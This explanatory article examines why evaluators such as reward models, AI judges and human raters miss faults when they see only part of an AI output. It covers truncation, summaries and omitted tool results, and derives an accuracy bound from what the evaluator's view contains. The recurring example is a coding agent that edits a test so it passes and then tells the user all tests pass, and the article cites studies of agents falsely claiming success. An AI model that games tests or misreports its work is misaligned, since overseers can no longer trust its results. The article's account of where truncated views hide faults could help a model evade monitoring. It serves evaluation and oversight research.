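# Evaluators that cannot see the whole output they are judging

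## Outputs, evaluators and what evaluators are shown

An evaluator with a partial view is a person or program that scores an AI system's output after reading only some of it. This is common because developers score outputs to train, compare and monitor models, and those outputs now include reports many pages long and records of hours of work. The evaluator may receive a text that a program has truncated, skim a complete one, or read only the closing message, but the score still applies to the whole output.

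The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy for language models as a probability distribution over completions, so that given a prompt x, it produces an output y with probability π(y | x). The output may be a single written answer. When the policy works as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line over many steps, the output is a trajectory, which is the full record of its messages, actions, tool results and final reply.

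The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. It may be a human rater, a reward model or an AI judge. A human rater typically compares two outputs and picks the better one. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers use a set of them to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts these numbers until σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) matches the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. The standard design computes the number from the model's internal state at the last token of the text, so an output of any length gets one number. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade an output or choose between two, and it needs no special training.

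Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, they train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the policy so that its outputs earn higher rewards. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench use AI judges to grade chat models against each other. Evaluators also monitor agents' runs and flag misconduct. A wrong score misstates a result on a benchmark, and in training it also changes the policy, which can learn to exploit whatever the evaluator misses.

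### A coding agent that weakens a test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a company's invoicing program and make its tests pass. The agent takes 1,000 steps. Somewhere in the middle, it fails to correct one calculation. In the next three steps, it opens the test for that calculation, changes it to check only that a total exists instead of whether the total is correct, and reruns the tests, which now pass. The other steps are ordinary work. In its final reply, the agent says that the program works and all tests pass, but doesn't mention that it edited a test.

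Runs of this length already happen. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the announcement of a coding model, describes one run of 13 hours with over 1,000 tool calls and another with over 4,000. The fault is also familiar. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists modifying tests among the shortcuts that let an agent gain reward without doing the work. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, counts such an edit as test tampering only if it weakens or bypasses a check that the task requires and the final report conceals or misrepresents the edit. The invoicing run meets both conditions. False reports of success are also frequent among failures, at least in some settings. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that they made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly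 signal completion.

An AI judge can read only as much of such a run at once as fits in its context window, which must also hold its reply. The window is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models, and its *Models overview* equates that with roughly 555,000 or 750,000 words, depending on the model. These models can generate at most 128,000 tokens per request, so one written answer fits easily into the window of a judge of the same kind.

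An agent's run can exceed the window because it combines many requests and includes every file and tool result that the agent opens. If each step of the invoicing run adds 2,000 tokens, the trajectory comes to two million, twice the window. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites runs of more than 20 million tokens on one benchmark. It also describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person, had any outside effect, so the steps that matter can be a very small share of the record. Anthropic's interface returns an error when an input exceeds the window, so somebody has to shorten the record before the judge can read it.

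### The view

The view, v(y), is the part or version of the output y that reaches the evaluator. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) defines a judge as something that maps a view of a run to a verdict. The paper compares two views. The full view contains every step, and the reply-only view contains only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For the invoicing run, the reply-only view is two messages out of a thousand steps.

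The score depends on the output only through the view. An evaluator may give different scores on repeated readings, so let P(s | x, v(y)) be the probability that it assigns the score s to output y for prompt x. Then for any two outputs y and y′,

if v(y) = v(y′), then P(s | x, v(y)) = P(s | x, v(y′)) for every score s.

If a judge is shown the same view of two outputs, it gives them the same distribution of scores, however much their unseen parts differ. Suppose a second invoicing run, given the same request, corrects the calculation properly and ends with the same reply as the tampered run, word for word. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot, on average, score the honest run above the tampered one. A larger model or a better prompt would not help, because neither shows the judge any more of the output.

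Mohammadi's experiment shows this. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script produced correct runs and a second program planted one fault at a time in them. Four of the six types of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply identical to the one in the clean run. A judge with the reply-only view flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs at the same rates, so it was not detecting the faults. In all 151 pairs where it had judged both runs, it gave the same verdict, stated confidence and written reasons. The same model, when given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. In a later test with the reply-only view, the verdicts differed in one pair out of 200. Mohammadi attributes this to random variation in the software that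 ran the model, which is why the rule is stated in terms of distributions.

The rule assumes that the evaluator has no other source of facts, so it does not cover a judge that can call tools, retrieve documents or inspect the state of the system, as Mohammadi notes. It does apply to panels of judges. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models an evaluator's observations as sorting situations into cells, where the evaluator cannot tell apart two situations in the same cell. Adding an evaluator helps the group distinguish more situations only if the new evaluator can tell apart a pair that the others cannot. Ten judges who all read only the same final reply therefore cannot distinguish two situations that produce that reply.

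*Runtime Verification* (2026), lecture notes on checking programs while they run, defines two executions as indistinguishable to an observer when they yield the same sequence of observations. For example, an observer who can detect the events p and r but not e records "p, p, r" whether or not e happened at the second step.

An evaluator that sees only part of an output has to guess at the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this guess for a human rater in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A function O turns the true course of events s into what the person observes, O(s). The person forms a belief B about which events could have produced that observation, and scores the output by averaging its true worth G under that belief. The paper writes this score as (B·G)(O(s)). In their example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. A user who finds no error in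 the log cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. An optimistic user scores the log well and a suspicious user scores it badly, but each gives the same score to every run that would have produced that log.

### Four ways a view becomes partial

The simplest case is truncation, in which a program cuts the text at a fixed length and discards the rest. A judge that receives only the first 200,000 tokens of the invoicing run does not see the altered test. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models on Indian financial regulation, reports that its own evaluation software had capped the judge's input at 300 or 500 characters. After fixing the fault, the researchers judged the 449 affected items again, and 52 verdicts changed, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect.

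An inattentive evaluator receives the whole text but overlooks some of it. A human rater with an hour to judge a thousand steps will skim, and models have a similar weakness. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted an error at different positions in long answers and found that the accuracy of reward models depended on its position. Inattention fits the definition of a view less neatly than truncation does. Because the delivered text is complete, v(y) has to mean what the evaluator took in, which nobody can observe directly and which may vary between readings. When the evaluator is a model, every delivered token also enters the computation, so a passage it overlooks can still shift the score a little, and the rule about equal views holds only approximately.

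A view can also be a summary. Anthropic's compaction service summarises the earlier parts of a conversation as it nears the limit of the context window. A judge that reads the invoicing run after compaction might find "updated the test suite" in place of the three steps that weakened the test. A summary may contain text that does not appear in the output, including statements that the output contradicts.

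Omission is the removal of a whole component, such as the tool results or everything before the final reply. Lang and colleagues point out that people who rate ChatGPT's answers do not see the web pages it consulted. Omission can be sensible when the question is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether agents exaggerated how many files they had read. It received each agent's final reply and saved report, and a separate measurement of which files' contents had reached the agent, but neither the transcript nor the raw tool output. For that question, the measurement supplied what the transcript would have shown. The same material would not help a judge find a weakened test. The judge in *DecepEval* would be able to see such a change because it receives the code and tests from before and after the agent's changes, with the complete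 log of tool calls.

Evaluators can sometimes be shown the whole output. *DeReAct* (2026) used a judge with a one-million-token context window to read each complete trajectory. This prevents gaps caused by truncation, summary or omission, though the judge may still overlook parts of what it is given. In longer runs, these causes can also combine, for instance when a developer removes the tool results and then truncates the rest to fit.

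### Two neighbouring cases

Sometimes the policy itself stops early because developers cap the number of tokens it may generate. A model that reasons at length before answering can hit the cap before it reaches the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, warns that such an attempt scores zero even though the model was never allowed to finish. In one series of tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 59.2% of attempts hit a 256-token cap and accuracy was 51.55%; results came close to levelling off only at 512 tokens. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of them at the start of training, and notes that this may push a policy towards shorter responses.

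Engineers also use "truncation" when generation stops at a length cap, which can cause confusion. In that case the evaluator reads all of the output y, but y is itself incomplete. Raising the cap fixes this; the evaluator can't be shown more of y because no more exists.

In the other case, the evaluator reads the whole answer but lacks the document it concerns. For example, a judge that sees a summary but not the original article may be unable to tell whether the summary is accurate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of evaluators that gather their own evidence, explains more generally that the verdict may depend on workspace files, database records or live web pages that are not in the text the judge receives. A judge that cannot look them up relies on its prior expectations.

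For agents, this case can be hard to distinguish from omission. If the agent opened a file, the contents are part of the trajectory, and withholding them from the judge is omission. A database that the agent never queried is not part of the output, so even a judge with the complete trajectory would have to consult it separately. Lang and colleagues do not need this distinction, because the state in their model includes the agent's surroundings and the human observes only some of that state. The distinction matters in practice because showing the judge more of the record fixes an omission but cannot supply a fact that the record never contained.

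## Missing information, unused information and missing skill

A judge might pass the tampered invoicing run for any of three reasons. It may lack the information, for example if it receives only the final reply. It may lack the skill to recognise the fault, for example if it receives the edited test but lacks the knowledge that the task required a check on the amount. Or it may leave the information unused because it has both the edit and that knowledge but doesn't connect them. A more capable judge may have more skill and make better use of the information it receives, but it doesn't receive any more information.

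### The limit set by the view

The rule about equal views covers faults that never show, but many faults leave a trace in the view some of the time. To cover these, let P₀ be the distribution of views of clean outputs and P₁ the distribution of views of faulty ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of views B:

TV(P₀, P₁) = sup over B of |P₀(B) − P₁(B)|.

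It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It limits an evaluator's balanced accuracy (BA), which is the average of the share of faulty outputs flagged and the share of clean outputs passed. Tossing a coin gives 50%. For every evaluator,

BA ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁).

The proof is short. Suppose that an evaluator passes the views in a set A and flags all others. It passes a share P₀(A) of the clean outputs and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the faulty ones, so

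BA = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½TV(P₀, P₁).

An evaluator reaches the limit if it passes exactly those views that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁. The limit also holds for an evaluator whose verdicts on the same view vary between readings, because it is in effect choosing at random among fixed rules, and its balanced accuracy is an average of theirs.

The inequality is classical. In their lecture notes *Modern Mathematical Statistics*, Bates and Tecchio (2024) prove it in terms of errors, showing that the smallest possible sum of the false alarm rate and the share of faults missed is 1 − TV.

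Suppose a judge reads a short extract from each invoicing run. The extract shows the altered test in 30% of tampered runs and never in honest ones. In the other 70% of tampered runs, it looks just like an extract from an honest run. TV is then 0.3, and no judge, however capable, can exceed 65% balanced accuracy. A judge reaches that limit by flagging only the runs where it sees the alteration, for a recall of 30% and no false alarms. If it also flags a random half of the other extracts, recall rises to 65%, but the false alarm rate rises to 50% and balanced accuracy falls to 57.5%. Another result in Bates and Tecchio's notes explains why guessing doesn't help. When TV is 0.3, clean views can be paired with faulty ones so that the two are identical 70% of the time.

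The limit does not apply to the share of verdicts that are correct. If one run in a hundred is faulty, a judge that passes every run is right 99% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Dividing the shortfall

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses the inequality to divide an evaluator's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. Let H be a class of evaluators with limited knowledge, such as those that know what addresses look like in general but not which address belongs to which customer. Let TV_H be the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any evaluator in H can achieve. Then, for an evaluator in H,

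1 − BA = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA).

Xu calls these the irreducible, knowledge and utilisation terms. The irreducible term is the loss from missing information, which even a perfect evaluator would incur. The knowledge term is the loss from not knowing what counts as a fault, and the utilisation term is the loss from failing to use the information the evaluator has. In the example above, suppose that a third of the visible alterations look wrong only to someone who knows the company's tax rules. For a judge that does not know them, TV_H is 0.2. If it scores 55%, its shortfall of 45 points is made up of 35 irreducible points, 5 for knowledge and 5 for utilisation.

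Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use similar terms for a different distinction. They study monitors that read a model's written reasoning to predict whether its output has some property, such as code that games its tests. Their "information gap" is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning, and their "elicitation error" is its error in judging an output once it knows what the output is. Both compare the monitor with an ideal monitor reading the same reasoning, so neither covers information that the reasoning lacks.

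Researchers have made a comparable division for radiologists by tracking their eyes. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, review a study of lung nodules missed on chest X-rays. In about 30% of misses, the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule. In 25% they rested on it briefly, and in 45% they stayed longer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cut-off between brief and longer looks as 600 milliseconds. A single cut-off may misclassify some errors, and a radiologist who looked longer may have lacked the skill to identify the nodule, or had the skill and misjudged it. Wu and Wolfe also describe an experiment that is easier to interpret, because the radiologists were all able to recognise the object in question, a gorilla. Researchers inserted a picture of it into a lung scan, and 20 of 24 radiologists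 searching for nodules failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average.

### Xu's data-leak experiment

Measuring the three terms requires knowing TV, so Xu built an artificial task in which TV is known exactly. A service holds personal details for many customers. A user asks for one of their own details, such as a delivery address, and an assistant states a value. The evaluator reads this exchange and decides whether the value has leaked from another customer.

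The task covers 40 kinds of detail, each with four possible values. A program draws two values of the right kind and randomly picks one as the user's. A clean reply states the user's value and a leak states the other. Because each value is equally likely to be the user's, clean and leaked replies have the same distribution and TV is 0. To make some leaks visible, Xu drew their values from a different kind of detail, so the assistant might give a blood type as a delivery address. TV equals the probability that a leak contains such a mismatch.

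Xu tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. At TV = 0 all nine scored at chance, the best possible result there. At TV = 1 every leak was a mismatch, and a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. Several gave almost the same verdict whatever they read. Xu found no relation between a model's capability and its shortfall, though only a strong relation would be detectable with nine models.

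Xu then told the models to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the detail requested. Among the seven models tested with and without this instruction, the average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. At TV = 0, it went from 50.3% to 49.2%. An instruction cannot add information to the view, so a clear gain at TV = 0 would have indicated a flaw in the task.

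Xu attributes the whole shortfall at TV = 1 to utilisation, reasoning that the models already know what an address looks like. In a contrasting version, one particular value from the correct list signalled a leak. An evaluator told which value it was could have scored 100%, but general knowledge of addresses would not identify it. The models averaged 49.8%, a shortfall Xu attributes to missing knowledge.

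Whether a shortfall counts as one of knowledge or utilisation depends on what one assumes the evaluator knows. Xu's original prompt asked whether the exchange was safe to release, without mentioning that a mismatched value is a sign of a leak. One could therefore assign much of the shortfall to the knowledge term, on the grounds that the models did not know what counted as a fault. Either way, telling them what to look for helped. Xu does not explain the remaining 16.2 points, but allows that limited capability may account for some of them.

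In another test, Xu gave six models the user's true value from the records, and they averaged 68.2%. When Xu also told them to compare it with the stated value, all six scored 100%. Without the record, models told to imagine a second run of the request and compare the results stayed at 50.4%. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, whereas random guessing from the list would have matched 25% of the time. The models also rarely recognised that they lacked information. When allowed to answer that they could not verify a case, they did so in only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to decide.

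The task is narrow, since the fault is always one wrong value, usually in a two-line exchange, although Xu also tried longer trajectories. Leaks also become visible in only one way. One added instruction changed the scores a lot, so other wordings might too. The limit itself holds for any task, but the 60.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a current judge would use the evidence in a real coding run.

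### The same judges with and without the source

Nobody knows TV for real outputs, but researchers can keep the judge fixed and change its input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) did this with 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7% when they saw only the claim, and between 77.5% and 79.5% when they also saw the document. The judges were missing a source document rather than part of the output, but the limit applies to whatever input an evaluator gets. Kumar and colleagues point out that the three similar scores do not rule out a better judge scoring higher without the document.

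Extra text helps only if it carries relevant information. In a question-answering test, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the source for a different question. Its recall rose from 60.7% to 76.1%, but its false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, because it flagged more passages whether or not they contained errors. With the right source, recall was 92.3% and false complaints fell to 7.5. In an analysis of 166 answers, the source accounted for the whole gain in recall, while a stated list of requirements produced the largest fall in false complaints. This fits Xu's result that evaluators need both the evidence and a procedure for using it, but it is weaker support than a planned test would give, because Kumar and colleagues chose this analysis after their original prediction had failed.

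### Inferring a hidden fault from style

An evaluator can sometimes detect a fault that lies entirely in the part it cannot see. For example, if agents that tamper with tests tend to write vaguer final replies, then replies from tampered and honest runs have different distributions, so TV is above 0 and a judge can beat chance without seeing the test. The limit still holds, because TV includes every difference in the view that correlates with the fault. In the earlier example, the limit was 65% only because the other 70% of extracts looked exactly like honest ones.

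Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms for half a second each. They measured how often a radiologist would rate a random abnormal case above a random normal one, where 50% is chance. The median was about 65% for the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other breast, and 55.5% for images taken before a cancer developed, with no visible sign of it. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, replicated the effect and also found the signal weak. In earlier work that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones after a glimpse, but did no better than chance when asked to mark the abnormality.

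Such a signal changes the probability that an output is faulty but does not prove whether it is. Suppose 10% of runs are tampered with, and the final reply is vague in 40% of those and 20% of honest ones. A vague reply then raises the probability of tampering from 10% to 18%, so more than four in five vague replies still come from honest runs. A judge could use vagueness to choose runs for closer inspection, but not to identify which test had changed.

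AI judges that guess in this way can raise many false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge check news summaries without the articles, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. The cue may also be an accident of the data. In the first version of Xu's task, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a model could beat chance by distrusting large values. Two AI judges had nevertheless certified that no case could be decided from one exchange. After Xu removed the cue, the average score of models that had the true record but no instruction to compare fell from 90% to 68.2%.

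### Knowing the policy's average quality

An evaluator's view may also include the name of the policy that produced an output, and the evaluator may know how well that policy usually performs. Suppose that policy A tampers in 5% of its runs and policy B in 40%, and that an evaluator receives equal numbers from each. If it reads only the name and flags every run by B, it catches 89% of the tampered runs and wrongly flags 39% of the honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Within either policy's runs, its balanced accuracy is 50%, because it flags all of B's runs and none of A's, whether or not they were tampered with.

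Knowing the averages helps a developer choose between A and B, but not among candidates in best-of-N sampling, because those all come from one policy and its average applies equally to each of them.

An author's name can also change how an evaluator judges the content. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same paper but varied which author's name, if any, they saw. Of the reviewers shown only a prominent author's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those shown no name and 65% of those shown only a little-known author's name.

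AI judges respond to labels too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The same sets scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on average, depending on the criterion, when they were labeled as the judge's own work rather than another model's. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used the names of real models in a small study of 30 blog posts. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, but only 18.5% of the time when they carried Gemini's name. Saraf and colleagues recommend hiding the names. This removes any information a true name gives about average quality, but the judge then has to rely on the output alone.

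## Evaluators given a cut-off output

When a program truncates an output, the cost to the evaluator is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and the evaluator receives only the first k. If a faulty answer has one short fault, which is equally likely to be anywhere and leaves no trace elsewhere, the evaluator sees it with probability k/n. TV is then k/n, and the limit on balanced accuracy becomes

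BA ≤ ½ + k/(2n).

For an answer of 2,000 tokens, the limit is 75% if the evaluator receives the first half and about 60% if it receives the first 412 tokens. The limit would be lower if faults cluster near the end, and higher if real openings contain hints about what follows. Most of the experiments below measure how good those hints are.

### Where cuts come from

Developers often set a length limit below the model's context window to save memory. When a text is too long, the software can stop with an error, skip the text or cut it. *Config Explanation*, the settings guide for the reinforcement learning library verl, lists an error as the default for prompts that are too long. Users can instead cut the prompt from the left, which keeps the end, from the right, which keeps the beginning, or from the middle, which keeps roughly equal amounts of both. An AI judge reads the output it grades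 as part of its prompt, so anyone who trains a judge with such a library has to choose among these options.

According to the documentation page *reward trainer*, Hugging Face's training library TRL by default drops any pair in which either text exceeds 1,024 tokens when it trains a reward model. This keeps truncated answers out of the training data, but it also excludes long ones, so the model's scores for long reports are extrapolations.

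Silent cuts, such as the one in the Indian financial regulation tests, are harder to notice. Programs can also cut off the source text that an answer is about, as in a disputed experiment that a later section covers.

Suppose a developer can show the judge only 200,000 of the two million tokens in the invoicing run. Keeping the first 200,000 includes the request and the early work, while keeping the last 200,000 includes the last steps and the final reply. Keeping 100,000 from each end gives the judge a beginning and an end that fit together, but leaves out the altered test, which was in the middle. Unless the software marks the gap, the judge may not detect that anything is missing.

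### PairRM and the policies trained with it

PairRM is a small reward model (0.4 billion parameters) that compares two answers side by side instead of scoring each one separately. LLM-Blender, the 2023 research project behind it, lists a maximum of 1,224 tokens for the prompt, 412 for each answer and 2,048 in total. An earlier version allowed 128 tokens each for the prompt and the two answers.

The figure of 412 is a minimum. LLM-Blender's published code encodes the prompt first, cutting it at 1,224 tokens if necessary, and then divides the rest of the 2,048 tokens equally between the two answers. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore leaves 999 for each answer. The code cuts longer answers without warning. When a user compares two conversations, the code joins all of the assistant's replies in each one into a single text, so the limit applies to all the replies together and the last ones are cut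 first.

Snorkel AI, a data company, used PairRM to train a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. The model wrote five answers to each prompt and PairRM ranked them. The company then trained the model on the top and bottom answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers without scoring new outputs during training. The company repeated the process three times. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the trained model won 30.22% of comparisons. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers raised this to 34.86%.

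*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which also used PairRM to rank answers, reports that its trained model's answers on that benchmark averaged 2,736 characters, or about 680 tokens at four characters per token. PairRM could read two answers of this length in full if the prompt was also no longer than about 680 tokens, so it probably saw most typical answers whole. However, the average doesn't show how long the longest answers were, and it was measured on the finished model's answers, not the ones PairRM ranked in training.

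Answers also grew during training. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* attributes this to PairRM choosing longer answers more often, and Snorkel AI suspected the same bias. As answers grow, more of them reach the limit in each round, so a limit that is generous at the start of training may not be by the end.

Later reward models accept longer texts. A PairRM variant from LLM-Blender keeps the first 670 tokens of each answer and the last 2,030 of the preceding conversation. Skywork trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 series on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, about 40 times PairRM's minimum, and recommends staying within that length. Nearly any chat answer would fit, but the invoicing run would still be more than 100 times too long.

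### Reward models trained on openings

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of an answer a reward model needs in training. They took datasets of paired answers with the better one labelled, kept the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each answer's tokens, and trained a reward model from Google's Gemma-2B on each version. They then measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, as the share of pairs in which it scored the better answer higher.

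| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Cutting the answers in half made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets and raised it on RLHFlow. Keeping only a quarter of each answer lowered accuracy on all four, by 3 to 10 points. Qi and colleagues included SHP, whose answers were written by people, to check that the pattern was not a by-product of how language models generate text.

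Accuracy changed more within individual categories than in the totals. With the Skywork data, keeping 40% lowered accuracy on the benchmark's chat pairs from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning pairs from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain with RLHFlow at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning pairs, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise from the data. However, they give one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between training runs, and some category scores fluctuate as more is cut. The half-point advantage of 76.35% over 75.85% is therefore not much evidence that truncation helps.

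A further test used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. Accuracy on truthfulness was 85% with full answers, 81% with the first fifth and 64% with the first tenth. The first fifth of an answer is unlikely to contain most of its false statements, so the reward model had probably learned to recognise something else, perhaps a competent style. UltraFeedback mixes answers from models of very different ability, and style may be enough to identify the weaker ones. Like a policy's name, style would help little in choosing among several answers from the same policy.

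Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on truncated answers. The original model won 21.45% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length. Training on full answers raised this to 24.90% and training on the first half raised it to 25.19%, but training on the first quarter lowered it to 21.13%. The paper warns that alignment with truncated data is "shallow" because it may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

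### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, instead shortened the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral model trained with DPO from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

Most of that gain came from equalising the lengths. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first half of every answer, the win rate was 17.2%. With SimPO, a related training method, keeping half of each answer lowered the win rate from 20.0% to 17.0%, whereas equalising the lengths raised it to 24.2%. In some settings, the equal-length method also lowered scores. For a Llama-3 model trained with DPO, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%, but lowered the uncorrected rate from 63.3% to 58.2% and the win rate on Arena-Hard,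 a set of technical questions, from 36.3% to 29.1%.

Xiao and colleagues prove a condition under which training on openings leads to the same best policy as training on whole answers. Let R(y≤k) be the reward that the first k tokens of answer y earn, and let V(y≤k) be the further reward that the best policy could expect if it continued from there. The probability that opening y≤k beats opening y′≤k must then be

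σ([R(y≤k) + V(y≤k)] − [R(y′≤k) + V(y′≤k)]).

The term V represents the missing text. Nobody can calculate V directly, so Xiao and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it is nearly the same for both answers once the openings are long enough.

To check this, they cut 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback at various points, had a model complete each opening several times, and scored the completed answers with a reward model. On average, openings of the better answers led to higher scores, and the gap appeared early, grew with the length of the opening, and then levelled off. In another test, they cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, had a model write a new ending, and compared the result with the shorter answer. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in three settings.

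Even a few reversed rankings may matter. In a comparison using SimPO and Llama-3-8B, equal-length cuts raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points in the two settings where 98.5% and 98.9% of rankings, respectively, stayed the same. They lowered it by 2.8 points in the third, where 93.8% did. The reversals may not be the cause, because there were only three settings and the paired answers were closest in quality in the one where the win rate fell.

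These tests measure how good an answer is likely to be, given its opening. They do not measure how good its real ending was, because a new ending replaced it. Qi and colleagues came closer to that by scoring the actual answers at different cut-off points. Their scorer used a policy that had undergone DPO and gave a text y the score

β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the same model before DPO and β is a constant. A text scores higher the more DPO has raised its probability. The preferences from these scores agreed well with the dataset's labels when the scorer read only the opening, and better when it read more.

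### Removing the end of a solution

The result is less favourable in mathematics. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested unchanged reward models with parts of their input removed. A 7B model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in four datasets, and a reward model picked one. Average accuracy was 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with a 1.5B reward model given the full input. Removing the question lowered accuracy to 66.1%, removing the first half of the solution's steps lowered it to 65.5%, and removing the last half lowered it to 64.6%, which eliminated nearly all the benefit of selection.

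A larger reward model, with 7B parameters, scored 67.4% with the full text and 67.2% without the question. Xu and colleagues report an average of 64.5% without the last half of the steps, but the scores they list for the four collections average 65.5%. Based on the 65.5% average, the reward model kept a little over a third of its benefit.

The loss was smaller for a much weaker policy, a 1B Llama model that averaged 24.8% without selection. Picking the best of eight solutions raised accuracy to 35.2%, or to 32.6% when the reward model did not see the last half of each solution. Perhaps a weak policy makes more of its mistakes early, where a reward model that sees only the first half can find them. Removing the question instead lowered accuracy about as much for this policy, to 32.2%. Replacing the question with one from a different problem lowered it to 24.0%, slightly below the accuracy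 without selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. That may explain why leaving out the question did little harm, while supplying the wrong one did a lot. A missing ending is harder to make up for because, in mathematics, the ending usually contains the final answer.

### Whether the opening is enough

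One could take the results for chat answers as evidence that truncation is harmless. The argument needs four premises:

1. A reader can usually recognise the better of two answers from their openings.
2. An evaluator that receives only openings therefore gives nearly the same verdicts as one that receives whole answers.
3. The verdicts that do change are not important ones.
4. This remains true when developers use the verdicts to select outputs or train a policy.

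Openings are clearly informative in the data that researchers have used, but those data are a favourable case, because the two answers in a pair often come from different models or differ in quality throughout. Refusals are an extreme example, since a model usually refuses in its first few words. Xiao and colleagues raised a Mistral model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% with equal-length training, and attribute the gain to this early difference. They warn that their method may not work when a response's quality depends on its ending, as in mathematics. Candidates from a single policy can also be almost identical for many steps. If an honest and a tampered invoicing run differ only from step 500 onwards, an evaluator that receives the first 400 steps cannot tell them apart.

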